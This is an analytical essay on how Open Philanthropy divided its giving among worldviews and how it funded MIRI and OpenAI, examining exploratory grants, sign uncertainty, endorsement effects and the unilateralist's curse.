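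The size of each bucket would depend on how plausible its worldview was, how much was at stake if that worldview was right, and hypothetical bargains between worldviews. In one bargain, the long-termist bucket would get more money if the risk of civilisation's permanent collapse within 100 years turned out to be above a certain level, and the near-termist buckets would get more if it was below another. The update did not specify either level. New evidence would change the division most directly through this part of the plan.

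Open Philanthropy expected to give at least half of its capital to long-termist work and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky would have felt uncomfortable spending everything on speculative projects, and other board members worried about deceiving themselves. According to the update, if the foundation funded only long-termist work, it would rarely be able to see or learn from the effects of that work. The funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

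These shares applied to all the money the foundation would eventually give, not to each year separately. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reported about $90 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017 and well over $100 million in other grants. Open Philanthropy's *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* put the top charities' amount for 2018 at $64 million, based on the 10% assumption.

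The foundation was also willing to pay for research into the worldviews, although it expected to find few opportunities. Open Philanthropy later made a "worldview investigations" function a major priority. This was the policy's closest equivalent to the pilot of approach B, because the research could have changed the size of every bucket. In its 2018 update, however, the foundation favoured stable budgets and gradual changes over several years. This helps specialist staff plan, but a foundation gains less from what it discovers if it moves its money slowly.

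### The division in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's *worldview diversification* page, published after the foundation changed its name, gives evidence a smaller role. It says that disagreements between worldviews "can't be resolved simply by gathering more information", because they also concern values and methods. If so, dividing money between worldviews is mostly a hedge. Further reflection might still change the foundation's mind, but it can do that without spending hundreds of millions of dollars on grants.

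Alexander Berger described a partly different practice in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The foundation has historically tried to make the last dollar do equal good within causes and "sometimes across" them, by moving money to whichever option offered a higher return. Comparing returns across worldviews requires the common unit that the policy's defenders say may not exist. Berger acknowledged that some budget decisions between worldviews remained zero-sum.

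He also said he had been sceptical that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, and had kept half expecting progress to slow. By early 2026, he saw continued fast progress as the default. Staff had already decided in early 2025 that more capable AI made technical safety research easier, and more than tripled their grants for it that year. In both cases they learned from watching AI improve, which they could have done without funding several worldviews. But the earlier spending had given them an experienced AI team that could act on what they learned, as Karnofsky's argument about option value had predicted.

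Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million. If both totals count grants the same way, that is around 40% of the money, so long-termist grants could have made up the half planned in 2018.

The share of money going to each worldview changed sharply in 2026. The foundation had committed $175 million for the year to GiveWell's recommendations, which GiveWell reported would probably be a little over 10% of the foundation's giving, close to the 2018 figure. Coefficient Giving then raised the commitment to $1 billion, which would have increased the share to about 40% if its other giving had stayed the same. The actual share is probably lower, because Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced growth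 in those fields and in farm animal welfare.

The foundation called the $1 billion a one-off surge. It said it expected much more philanthropic money to arrive in the next few years and wanted charities to start expanding early enough to use it well. Diminishing returns don't explain such a jump, because under the power law a bigger budget leaves the best shares unchanged. Nor does a new view of what matters, since the foundation did not say that it now found the case for helping the world's poorest people more convincing.

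## Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, an approach it doubted

Open Philanthropy had defended dividing its money among worldviews on the grounds that there was no common unit for comparing them. It could not defend funding rival approaches to AI safety in the same way. Yet between 2016 and 2020 it gave MIRI more than $14 million, after concluding that MIRI's main research agenda had little potential compared with other work it might fund.

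MIRI called that agenda Agent Foundations. Its researchers wanted a mathematical account of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, including about itself and about facts it had no time to work out. They expected developers without such an account to make mistakes in designing advanced AI, and thought even small mistakes could be catastrophic.

### The 2016 review

In 2016 MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year, and Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. The foundation asked MIRI for its best recent work, preferably by newer staff, to judge what an extra researcher would contribute. This was sensible, since MIRI's older successes might be a poor guide to what its next few hires would achieve.

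MIRI sent the foundation four papers and a result on "logical induction" that it had not yet written up. Each paper was read by two of the foundation's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. They did not see the logical induction result, because MIRI had asked the foundation to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, and both wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours on his own trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Staff and advisers then discussed it all at a day-long meeting.

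They were mostly unimpressed, and compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student with no supervisor might produce in one to three years. One exception was a paper on software that proves theorems about its own reasoning. Its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that solving them was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, produced AI powerful enough to transform society within 20 years. The foundation called its low opinion of the agenda's potential particularly tentative.

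MIRI had warned the foundation that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Nate Soares, its executive director, later said he had given one of the papers an 8% chance of being considered good by outside reviewers, and another a 20% chance.

If bad reviews were equally likely whether or not the research was valuable, they gave the foundation no evidence about its value. But if they were slightly more likely for worthless research, a good review could be much stronger evidence than a bad one. Suppose the foundation gives the research a 10% chance of being valuable, and a reviewer is impressed by valuable research 20% of the time and by worthless research 4% of the time. An unimpressed reviewer then lowers the estimate only to 8.5%, while an impressed one raises it to 36%. On figures like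 these, the foundation was right not to treat the bad reviews as decisive, and right to pay attention if a good one arrived.

MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were generally negative and called most of the criticisms reasonable. It added that two of the papers had led directly to logical induction, which it considered a more important result. Soares explained that the proof in one of them had taken less than a week, and that the hard part had been noticing that two natural ways of handling uncertainty about mathematics did not fit together. One commenter was sceptical. He struggled to imagine a fairer hearing, because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. He thought a better explanation was that MIRI was on the wrong track or was not doing much good research.

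### Why it gave $500,000 anyway

The foundation thought it could make a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It settled on $500,000 for one year.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly as a hedge against having misjudged its research. Few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about it. If the foundation was wrong, refusing the money could have been a serious mistake, because the usual funders of research were unlikely to provide it.

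Open Philanthropy also wanted a wider range of approaches. MIRI's staff thought catastrophic accidents were unusually likely and that general safety measures would be hard to build, and the foundation wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail. This reason for funding MIRI does not depend on its Agent Foundations agenda succeeding. By finding flaws in other groups' methods, MIRI could have made work on the foundation's preferred approaches more valuable.

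There was also a chance that MIRI would improve. Most of its researchers were fairly new, in May 2016 it had announced a second research agenda based on machine learning, and nobody outside MIRI had yet properly examined its logical induction result.

The remaining reasons concerned past work. MIRI had been writing about the problem of giving AI systems the right values since at least 2001, when very few others were, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. The foundation also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the considerable time they had spent on the review, although it said that this would not have justified the full amount. Rewarding people for past work can encourage others to start neglected work, or to cooperate with a demanding review, if they expect similar treatment.

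Only two of these reasons, the possibilities of error and improvement, had much to do with learning about MIRI's research. Learning also had little to do with the size of the grant. The foundation chose the amount that would most accurately signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but did not merit full funding. The amount was also close to what it expected to give its stronger academic grantees. If the foundation had been designing a test, it would have asked what MIRI could produce with the money that would change its mind.

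The foundation said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, and that it would probably reassess it more thoroughly after two. To renew it then, the foundation would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". Stating these conditions in advance made the grant easier to judge later, but the third was loose enough to justify renewal on many grounds.

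### How much doubt justifies how much money

In 2017, before the second grant, Dewey published his own assessment of the part of the agenda on designing highly reliable agents. He found the basic argument for it reasonable, namely that developers who do not understand what they are building will make mistakes, and that basic science has often uncovered important truths nobody could have predicted. But he knew of no case where this sort of complete mathematical description had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also thought that more AI researchers would have become enthusiastic about the work if it were very promising.

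Dewey thought that if there was relatively little other safety research, a mature version of the research would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought other approaches were likely to make the research unnecessary, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He would not go as low as 1%, because MIRI's staff were thoughtful, had a good record and disagreed with him.

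Soares replied with an example from software. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language made a seemingly small decision about how to mark the end of a piece of text, and it was still a major source of security flaws decades later. He feared similar early mistakes in AI, though he did not expect every flaw to lead to disaster and thought a project was more likely to fail because its system did not work or was obviously unsafe. The example shows that small early decisions can matter, but it does not resolve Dewey's doubt that MIRI's mathematics would help anyone make better ones.

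A funder cannot decide how much to give from a 10% chance alone. Dewey wanted enough of this research to continue that evidence about its usefulness would accumulate, other AI researchers could take it up, and the foundation would probably find out if it mattered more than it seemed to. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. This is a good argument for an exploratory grant, but a funder who follows it needs new evidence or a different argument before paying for a much larger programme.

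The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt had similar doubts but reached a more favourable conclusion. He decided to give his 2016 donation to MIRI, although he was not convinced that its agenda would solve AI safety. No other agenda had convinced him either, so he wanted the field to pursue several. Other technical safety work was growing fast and needed qualified people more than money, whereas MIRI had recently missed a fundraising target. So he guessed, with little confidence, that the value of money relative to labour was 5 to 20 times higher at MIRI than elsewhere in the field.

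He also thought the foundation's comparison with an unsupervised student was unfair, because stating a new problem precisely can be harder than solving it. He had once failed to see why decision theory mattered for AI safety, but MIRI's researchers convinced him more than a year later. He took that as a reason to give some weight to ideas they could not yet explain to him.

Cotton-Barratt's choice fits Landsburg's advice to small donors. Cotton-Barratt argued for diversity in the field as a whole, but gave his own donation to the one part he thought was short of money. His argument for giving there would weaken once a large funder filled the gap, which Open Philanthropy soon began to do.

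### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017 the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an increase that came sooner than it had expected. The annual rate was two and a half times that of the first grant, though still below the $1.5 million a year it had declined to give in 2016. Open Philanthropy explained that a leading machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet worked out. For example, someone who has not calculated the millionth digit of pi might give a 10% chance that it is a seven. The foundation had not previously found anyone as qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

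Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall, but the review had made it more confident that MIRI's research had at least some chance of being extremely valuable. Stronger evidence for the same small probability matters only to a funder who corrects for the optimiser's curse, because that funder would then discount the estimate less.

One favourable review means less if a funder has asked many people. With the made-up figures from earlier, if ten researchers read the work and exactly one is impressed, the estimate ends up just under 10%, about where it began. The real evidence was stronger, since most of the 2016 reviewers had never seen logical induction. The number of people the foundation consulted about the new result still matters, because a funder who keeps asking until someone is enthusiastic will often find such a person even when the work has little value.

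The foundation gave another reason for the increase, unrelated to MIRI's results. It had made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. This suggests that the 2016 grant was smaller partly because of how a larger one would have looked, and that some increase might have followed even without the review.

The sceptical commenter had bet Carl Shulman, another participant in these debates, $1,000 at even odds that the foundation's next evaluation of MIRI would not be more favourable. The commenter lost, and the money went to MIRI.

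### Did the first grant produce the evidence?

The new evidence that led the foundation to spend more a year later probably didn't depend on the $500,000 grant, although the grant resembled a successful pilot and was small beside the roughly $14 million that followed. Logical induction was already among the five items in the 2016 review, and by the time MIRI announced the grant, its researchers were writing up the result and planned to release it soon. MIRI also had at least $2.4 million in reserve, more than a year's spending. It would almost certainly have finished the paper without the grant, and the foundation could then have sent it to the same reviewer.

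The foundation therefore probably learned from the review rather than from making the grant, and a funder can explore an approach this way without funding it. The grant may have helped indirectly by rewarding MIRI for its cooperation and keeping its staff willing to answer questions. But MIRI had spent all that time on the 2016 review before it received any money. The prospect of a grant may have been enough to motivate it, though that prospect would motivate organisations less if the foundation often reviewed them and then gave them nothing.

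The grant may not have made MIRI larger. With four days left in its 2016 fundraiser, Soares reported that MIRI had received about $1.02 million that year from other sources, instead of the $1.6 million to $2 million it had expected. The grant brought the total to about $1.5 million, still less than MIRI had expected to receive without it. Soares worried that donors might be relying on Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, or might have taken its decision as a signal to give less. The sceptical commenter suspected that the critical review had put them off. If either explanation is right, some of the $500,000 only replaced lost donations, and Open Philanthropy would have learned little about what MIRI could achieve with an extra $500,000 a year.

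### Larger grants without a new review

The later grants were harder to justify as exploration.

| Grant | Amount | Period | How the foundation explained the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Strong reservations, outweighed by hedging, diversity, possible improvement and past work |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | Very positive review of logical induction; less worry about appearing to endorse MIRI |
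| February 2019 | $2.65 million, including a later addition | Two years | Similar pros and cons to before; a committee set the amount |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | Two years | Similar pros and cons to before; a committee set the amount |

These grants and the $150,000 that Open Philanthropy gave for a project to retrain programmers as safety researchers total about $14.8 million. About 70% of that came in 2019 and 2020. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) that it saw the basic case much as it had before, and it used the same words for the 2020 grant. Neither explanation described new evidence about the research or the thorough reassessment that Open Philanthropy had planned for 2018.

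The 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant together gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, almost three times the annual amount Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. MIRI (2020) estimated that this would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. MIRI's yearly spending had also grown, from $1.65 million in 2015 to about $7.7 million in 2020, far beyond the size Dewey had thought right for finding out whether its research was useful.

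The committee's method could account for some of the increase. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff and outside advisers each proposed how to divide a set budget among several organisations, and the foundation averaged their proposals. If four of five members proposed nothing for an organisation and the fifth proposed $10 million, the average would be $2 million, so one enthusiast can secure a large grant. Averaging automatically hedges between the members' opinions, but as with the donor who averaged allocations across two models of AI, it can produce a split that does less good than one chosen by comparing the options directly. A committee that compares MIRI with other effective altruist organisations could also rate it more highly than one that compares it with other AI safety research.

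### MIRI gives up its main approach

In December 2020, about eight months after MIRI announced the largest grant, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard, or MIRI had carried out the work badly. But progress was too slow for a field that had to finish before somebody built an advanced AI system.

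The project MIRI abandoned was a more engineering-heavy programme that it had started in 2017, and it continued its older work on agent foundations, so this does not directly vindicate the 2016 reviewers. But the two programmes shared a weakness. The newer one tried to build advanced AI on foundations other than ordinary machine learning, and the advisers had doubted that the older one would help if deep learning produced advanced AI first.

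MIRI kept most of the new programme's results private by default, which limited what anyone could learn from funding it. Outsiders could not check the work the way the reviewer had checked the logical induction work, so they relied largely on what MIRI told them. MIRI was candid about the failure, but announced it only after the foundation had committed most of the money.

The announcement also described a possible hedge within MIRI. Because its leaders were now less sure of the best approach, they considered making it a home for several research programmes. They remained just as pessimistic about the methods popular elsewhere.

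Open Philanthropy's support appears to have ended with the 2020 grant. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry gives a total of over $14.7 million by July 2022, which matches the sum of the grants up to 2020. The foundation may have stopped because the research had failed, which would mean it eventually acted on what it had learned. But MIRI may not have needed more money. MIRI (2024) said it had relied on support from 2020 and 2021 while it scaled back its research, and still expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024.

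By then MIRI had changed its approach. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its top priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans. It had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and it found politicians and the public more receptive than it had expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models built with deep learning, had impressed some of its staff and made them think that dangerous AI might need few further advances. In a poll that autumn, most of its researchers who answered expected human-level AI in under ten years. MIRI now feared a situation close to the one in which the foundation's advisers had expected its research to be least useful.

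The earlier grants may still have done good by keeping MIRI going until it found a new role. The foundation had noted in 2016 that MIRI had been useful before in unpredictable ways and might be again. If the campaign for an international halt reduces the risk, that could be the most valuable result of the grants. But unpredictable benefits are a weak reason for choosing one grantee over another, because a funder can hope for them from almost any capable group. The foundation had also worried in 2016 that MIRI's undiplomatic communication put mainstream researchers off the subject, and communication was now one of MIRI's main activities.

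In 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million, including matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that Moskovitz then gave $10 million, more than any single Open Philanthropy grant to the institute. According to MIRI (2025), the institute was by then supporting only a small amount of its own technical alignment research, so the gift mainly backed an approach that Open Philanthropy had not assessed in 2016.

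## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, a bet that might do harm

The worst likely result of the MIRI grants was wasted money. In March 2017, between the first and second of them, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, a non-profit founded in 2015 whose mission was to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. But most of OpenAI's work at the time was making AI more capable. If highly capable AI is dangerous, a grant to such a laboratory could leave the world worse off than no grant.

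The deal gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed this larger deal in response. The money was general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety.

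### Influence or information

The foundation wrote that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It expected the money alone to do some good, but mainly wanted a role in OpenAI's decisions about safety and governance. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly combined top researchers, leading results and an explicit aim of building AI that would transform society. If such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

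The foundation also hoped that working closely with OpenAI would show it which ways of reducing risk were promising, and would leave it better placed to react to events that nobody could predict ten years ahead. This is a claim about option value. To check the results, the foundation planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, asking whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to the foundation's own thinking. It would consider renewing the grant if OpenAI looked like a significant positive force, or if the foundation's involvement was helping OpenAI to become one. The second condition is lenient, because a director would have more room to improve OpenAI if it was behaving badly.

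Information alone would not explain the price well. Two of the technical advisers from the MIRI review, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed all of this. Karnofsky could presumably have learned a good deal about OpenAI from his housemates without the grant, but they could not give him a vote on its board.

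These ties also affected the judgement behind the grant. The foundation had relied largely on its technical advisers to decide which laboratories mattered most, and at least two of them worked at OpenAI. The advisers were right about OpenAI's importance, but disclosing the ties does not show whether the foundation could judge the company's effect on risk impartially.

What the foundation learned from the grant could do little to change its later funding of OpenAI. One of Elon Musk's lawyers, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, said Microsoft invested $13 billion in the company between 2019 and 2023. Another $10 million a year from the foundation would have bought little by comparison. A pilot grant needs a later decision to inform, and the foundation could still use what it learned to decide on grants to other AI safety groups.

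### Sign uncertainty

A funder faces *sign uncertainty* when it does not know whether achieving a goal would do good or harm on balance. This is worse than doubting whether the goal is achievable. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe as one example. Such regulation might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Another example is faster AI progress, which might make politics more cooperative by speeding up economic growth, or might leave too little time to prepare.

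The foundation compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units. The second has the same chance of the same benefit, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20

The second grant is twice as likely to help as to hurt, yet it is worth half as much as the first. If the harm were 200 units instead of 100, the second grant would be worth nothing. A funder whose other options yield 30 units per $1 million should make the first grant and refuse the second, even though the two grants have the same best case.

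A larger possible benefit does not necessarily make a grant that might do harm worth making, because whatever increases the benefit may also increase the harm. Suppose a grant to a laboratory has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected value is −5 units. If the laboratory turns out to be ten times as important as expected, both the good and the harm rise to 1,000 units, and the expected value falls to −50. The foundation argued that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important. That was a reason to think the grant could have a large effect, but not a reason to expect the effect to be good. Whether it would be good depended on the board seat and on whether OpenAI was better than whoever would otherwise have taken its place.

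Learning beforehand whether a grant will help or harm can be valuable. In the foundation's second example, a funder who could do this would refuse the grant in the harmful case and get 40 units on average instead of 20. Open Philanthropy accordingly put much of its governance funding into research on which goals would help, along with scholarships and other ways of building the field. It found uncertainty about whether a grant would help or harm to be more common in governance than in technical alignment research. The OpenAI grant belonged to both areas, and the foundation guessed that 35% to 90% of it supported governance.

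### When a small test is not harmless

Funders can stop only their own funding, which weakens the argument they often make that little can go wrong with an exploratory grant because they will stop if the results are bad.

Suppose each $1 million spent on a project has a 40% chance of doing one unit of good and a 60% chance of doing one unit of harm, depending on whether the project is helpful or harmful. A funder will learn which it is by making a $1 million grant, and will give another $20 million only if the project is helpful. In expectation, the first grant does 0.2 units of net harm and the second does 8 units of good, for a net good of 7.8 units.

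Suppose that other donors take the first grant as a sign of approval and give their own money, which they don't withdraw when the result comes in. Each $1 million from them does 0.2 units of harm on average. If the test is certain to work, they would have to add $39 million to cancel the test's value. If it has only a 25% chance of giving an answer in time, $9 million is enough. Researchers who join the project because of the grant have the same effect, and so does any progress that the grant speeds up, since nobody can reverse that progress after an unfavourable review.

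### Hoffman's argument about the price

Some observers thought that the foundation had got its board seat cheaply, since $30 million was about 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to receive. The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He reasoned that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was the foundation's public support. That support would lead people worried about AI risk to see OpenAI as a safety project as well as an AI laboratory.

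He worried less about people who already followed the subject than about newcomers who would arrive a year later. Someone deciding where to work or donate would find OpenAI among the AI safety grants of a foundation that many effective altruists trusted. The foundation also funded MIRI and other safety groups. If those groups said little about OpenAI's faults, the newcomer might think they all approved of OpenAI.

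A commenter objected that pledges are not cash, so $30 million might have been a significant part of what OpenAI could spend. Hoffman replied that this still left a problem. Either the grant substantially enlarged an organisation that he believed would increase the risk, or it was too small to matter and the foundation's real contribution was its reputation.

Later evidence makes the first possibility more plausible than the 3% figure suggests. KTVU's *Live updates* on the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI said he was its main early funder and had contributed $38 million. The foundation's grant was nearly as large.

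The foundation's own behaviour is also evidence for the second possibility. It had set its first grant to MIRI at $500,000 partly to signal a mixed opinion, so people could reasonably take a grant to OpenAI 60 times as large as a sign of a much higher opinion. By Hoffman's count, the OpenAI grant exceeded all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. The foundation explained the size, noting among other things that OpenAI had other income and so would not depend on it too heavily, but many more people would see the amount than read the explanation. The foundation also hoped that working with a leading laboratory would make safety research more respectable, and the same association could make OpenAI more respectable too.

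One commenter pointed out two weak points in the argument. She asked what evidence there was that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, given its famous founders, ample funding and success in recruiting. She also suggested that OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat only to be able to turn other groups away. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true, but that it added to his account rather than replacing it.

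The other, more serious weakness is that Hoffman's conclusion depends on his separate belief that OpenAI made AI more dangerous. Endorsement makes the grant's effect larger, whether that effect is good or bad. If OpenAI was safer than the laboratory that would otherwise have led the field, then sending it donors and researchers was a benefit of the grant. Hoffman was still right that the foundation should have counted endorsement when it compared the grant with its alternatives.

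### What would have happened without the grant

Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, later defended the grant in an online discussion. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round before 2019 and created its for-profit company sooner, or its other early funders would have given more. He hoped the foundation had slowed AI progress slightly by taking part. He also didn't think OpenAI had sold the board seat because it was short of money. Young organisations often give seats to major backers, and he remembered Sam Altman as welcoming but relaxed about a refusal.

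This is a good answer to anyone who blames the foundation for OpenAI's existence, since OpenAI was already operating when the grant arrived, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the money helped OpenAI move faster. A laboratory with an extra $10 million a year can run more experiments, and an early success can attract investors. If other donors would have given the same sum, the grant had almost no effect on speed. Only the people involved could judge how likely that was, and Moskovitz had a reason to defend the grant because he had paid for it.

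How much the grant could speed up dangerous AI before doing more harm than good depends on what the board seat achieved. Suppose that each extra month of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that the seat had a one in ten chance of improving OpenAI's conduct enough to lower the risk by 0.5 points. The seat then lowered the risk by 0.05 points in expectation, and the grant did good overall if it brought dangerous AI forward by less than about two weeks. If the chance of improving OpenAI's conduct was one in a hundred, the limit falls to about a day and a half. These numbers are invented, and informed people could easily disagree about each by a factor of ten.

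### What the board seat achieved

Moskovitz said Karnofsky had made room on the board for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He was unsure what he could legally reveal, and added that it is hard to show what any one director has changed.

Karnofsky discussed the grant in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster AI progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he rejected the view that OpenAI was a negative force. He credited it with setting some important precedents and thought it cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also considered the grant separately from OpenAI's overall effect, since much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in early decisions. He seems to have counted it among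 the foundation's better grants, although that sentence is garbled in the published transcript. He did not name a decision that had gone differently because he was on the board.

The 2017 disclosure hinted at a weakness in the arrangement. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, helped start Anthropic, a rival AI company, and he gave up the seat because of the conflict of interest. When he announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving the foundation's staff, he again mentioned his marriage to the president of a major AI company while discussing his part in funding decisions.

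In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, had once worked at Open Philanthropy. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Ilya Sutskever, another of those directors, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A board seat evidently carried real formal power, but that power was of limited use once employees and investors opposed the directors. The episode is little evidence of what Karnofsky achieved, because he had already left the board.

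Outsiders may never be able to settle the question, because they have no access to the board's discussions and can't observe an OpenAI that never received the grant. A director's best work may also be invisible, for instance if he talks colleagues out of a reckless plan before anyone announces it, and outsiders couldn't distinguish him from a director who achieved nothing. The foundation may well have learned from the partnership, but other funders of AI safety learned very little from its $30 million grant about whether board seats are worth buying.

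Christiano's return to OpenAI shows that the worry about endorsement remains. He led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021 and joined the board of its parent non-profit, and that board's Safety and Security Committee, in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices and asked people to judge the company by behaviour they could verify. Even so, the OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, presented the appointment as strengthening its governance, and a director can't stop an organisation from using his name as evidence that it is well run.

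### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten funders consider a risky project and nine decide that it would do more harm than good. If the tenth disagrees and can afford it alone, the project goes ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a couple of dozen rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but his decision alone was enough to start a plague.

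The curse does not require anyone to be selfish or biased. Like the optimiser's curse, it comes from selecting the highest of several uncertain estimates, except that here the estimates belong to different people. In the model, a project has a true value, and each person's estimate equals that value plus an independent random error. If the true value is negative and each person has probability p of mistakenly judging it positive, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is

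1 − (1 − p)^N

The table applies this to a harmful project with a true value of −1, assuming the errors in funders' estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Each funder pays for the project if its own estimate is above the bar in the first column.

| Bar for funding | One funder | Four funders | Ten funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 98% |
| 0 | 16% | 50% | 82% |
| 1 | 2% | 9% | 21% |

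The row with a bar of −0.5 represents exploratory grants. A funder who thinks the lessons are worth half a unit will pay for a project that looks slightly harmful. Each funder's allowance for learning may be sensible, but if four funders all reason this way, the chance that at least one of them funds the harmful project rises from 50% to 77%.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a remedy, the "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone make themselves less likely to do so. They can share their evidence, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. They can also act alone but set a higher bar, by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably than they did. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of one, the best bar is about 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With four funders, the higher bar does little to stop good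 projects, since a project with a true value of +1 still has a 94% chance of finding a funder, compared with almost 100% when the bar is zero.

The figures overstate the danger for funders who read the same research and talk to one another, because their errors are not independent. The OpenAI grant also fits the model only loosely, because Open Philanthropy spoke to safety organisations and other AI laboratories before deciding, and OpenAI's existence did not depend on the grant. But funders take a risk if they rely on Moskovitz's point that others would have supplied the money, because several donors could each use it to excuse a grant that none of them should make.

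One objection to the principle is historical. Bostrom and colleagues admitted that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They also admitted that Daniel Ellsberg might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, about the Vietnam War, if he had imagined a vote among others with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes that concession central to its reply. Bostrom and colleagues answered that people may remember the successes better, or that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it.

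How much weight a funder should give to other funders' refusals depends largely on whether a failed project would only waste money or would do damage that outlasts the grant. Nine refusals were a weak reason not to fund MIRI's mathematics, because a wrongly optimistic funder would have lost little besides the grant, and a group with only one possible funder could easily have disappeared. If nine others have refused to fund a laboratory that builds the dangerous technology, a funder should learn their reasons before making even a small grant.

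## Funding many approaches to AI safety in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when it could see few obvious ways to help. According to Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, it gave grantees a lot of freedom and so funded people who disagreed about both the dangers and the remedies. By 2025 these disagreements remained, but the foundation and several other funders had far more money to spread across people with different views.

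### Learning and coverage

A funder can support several approaches to AI safety to learn which ones work, or to hedge in case the one it favours fails. A programme can serve one of these purposes without serving the other.

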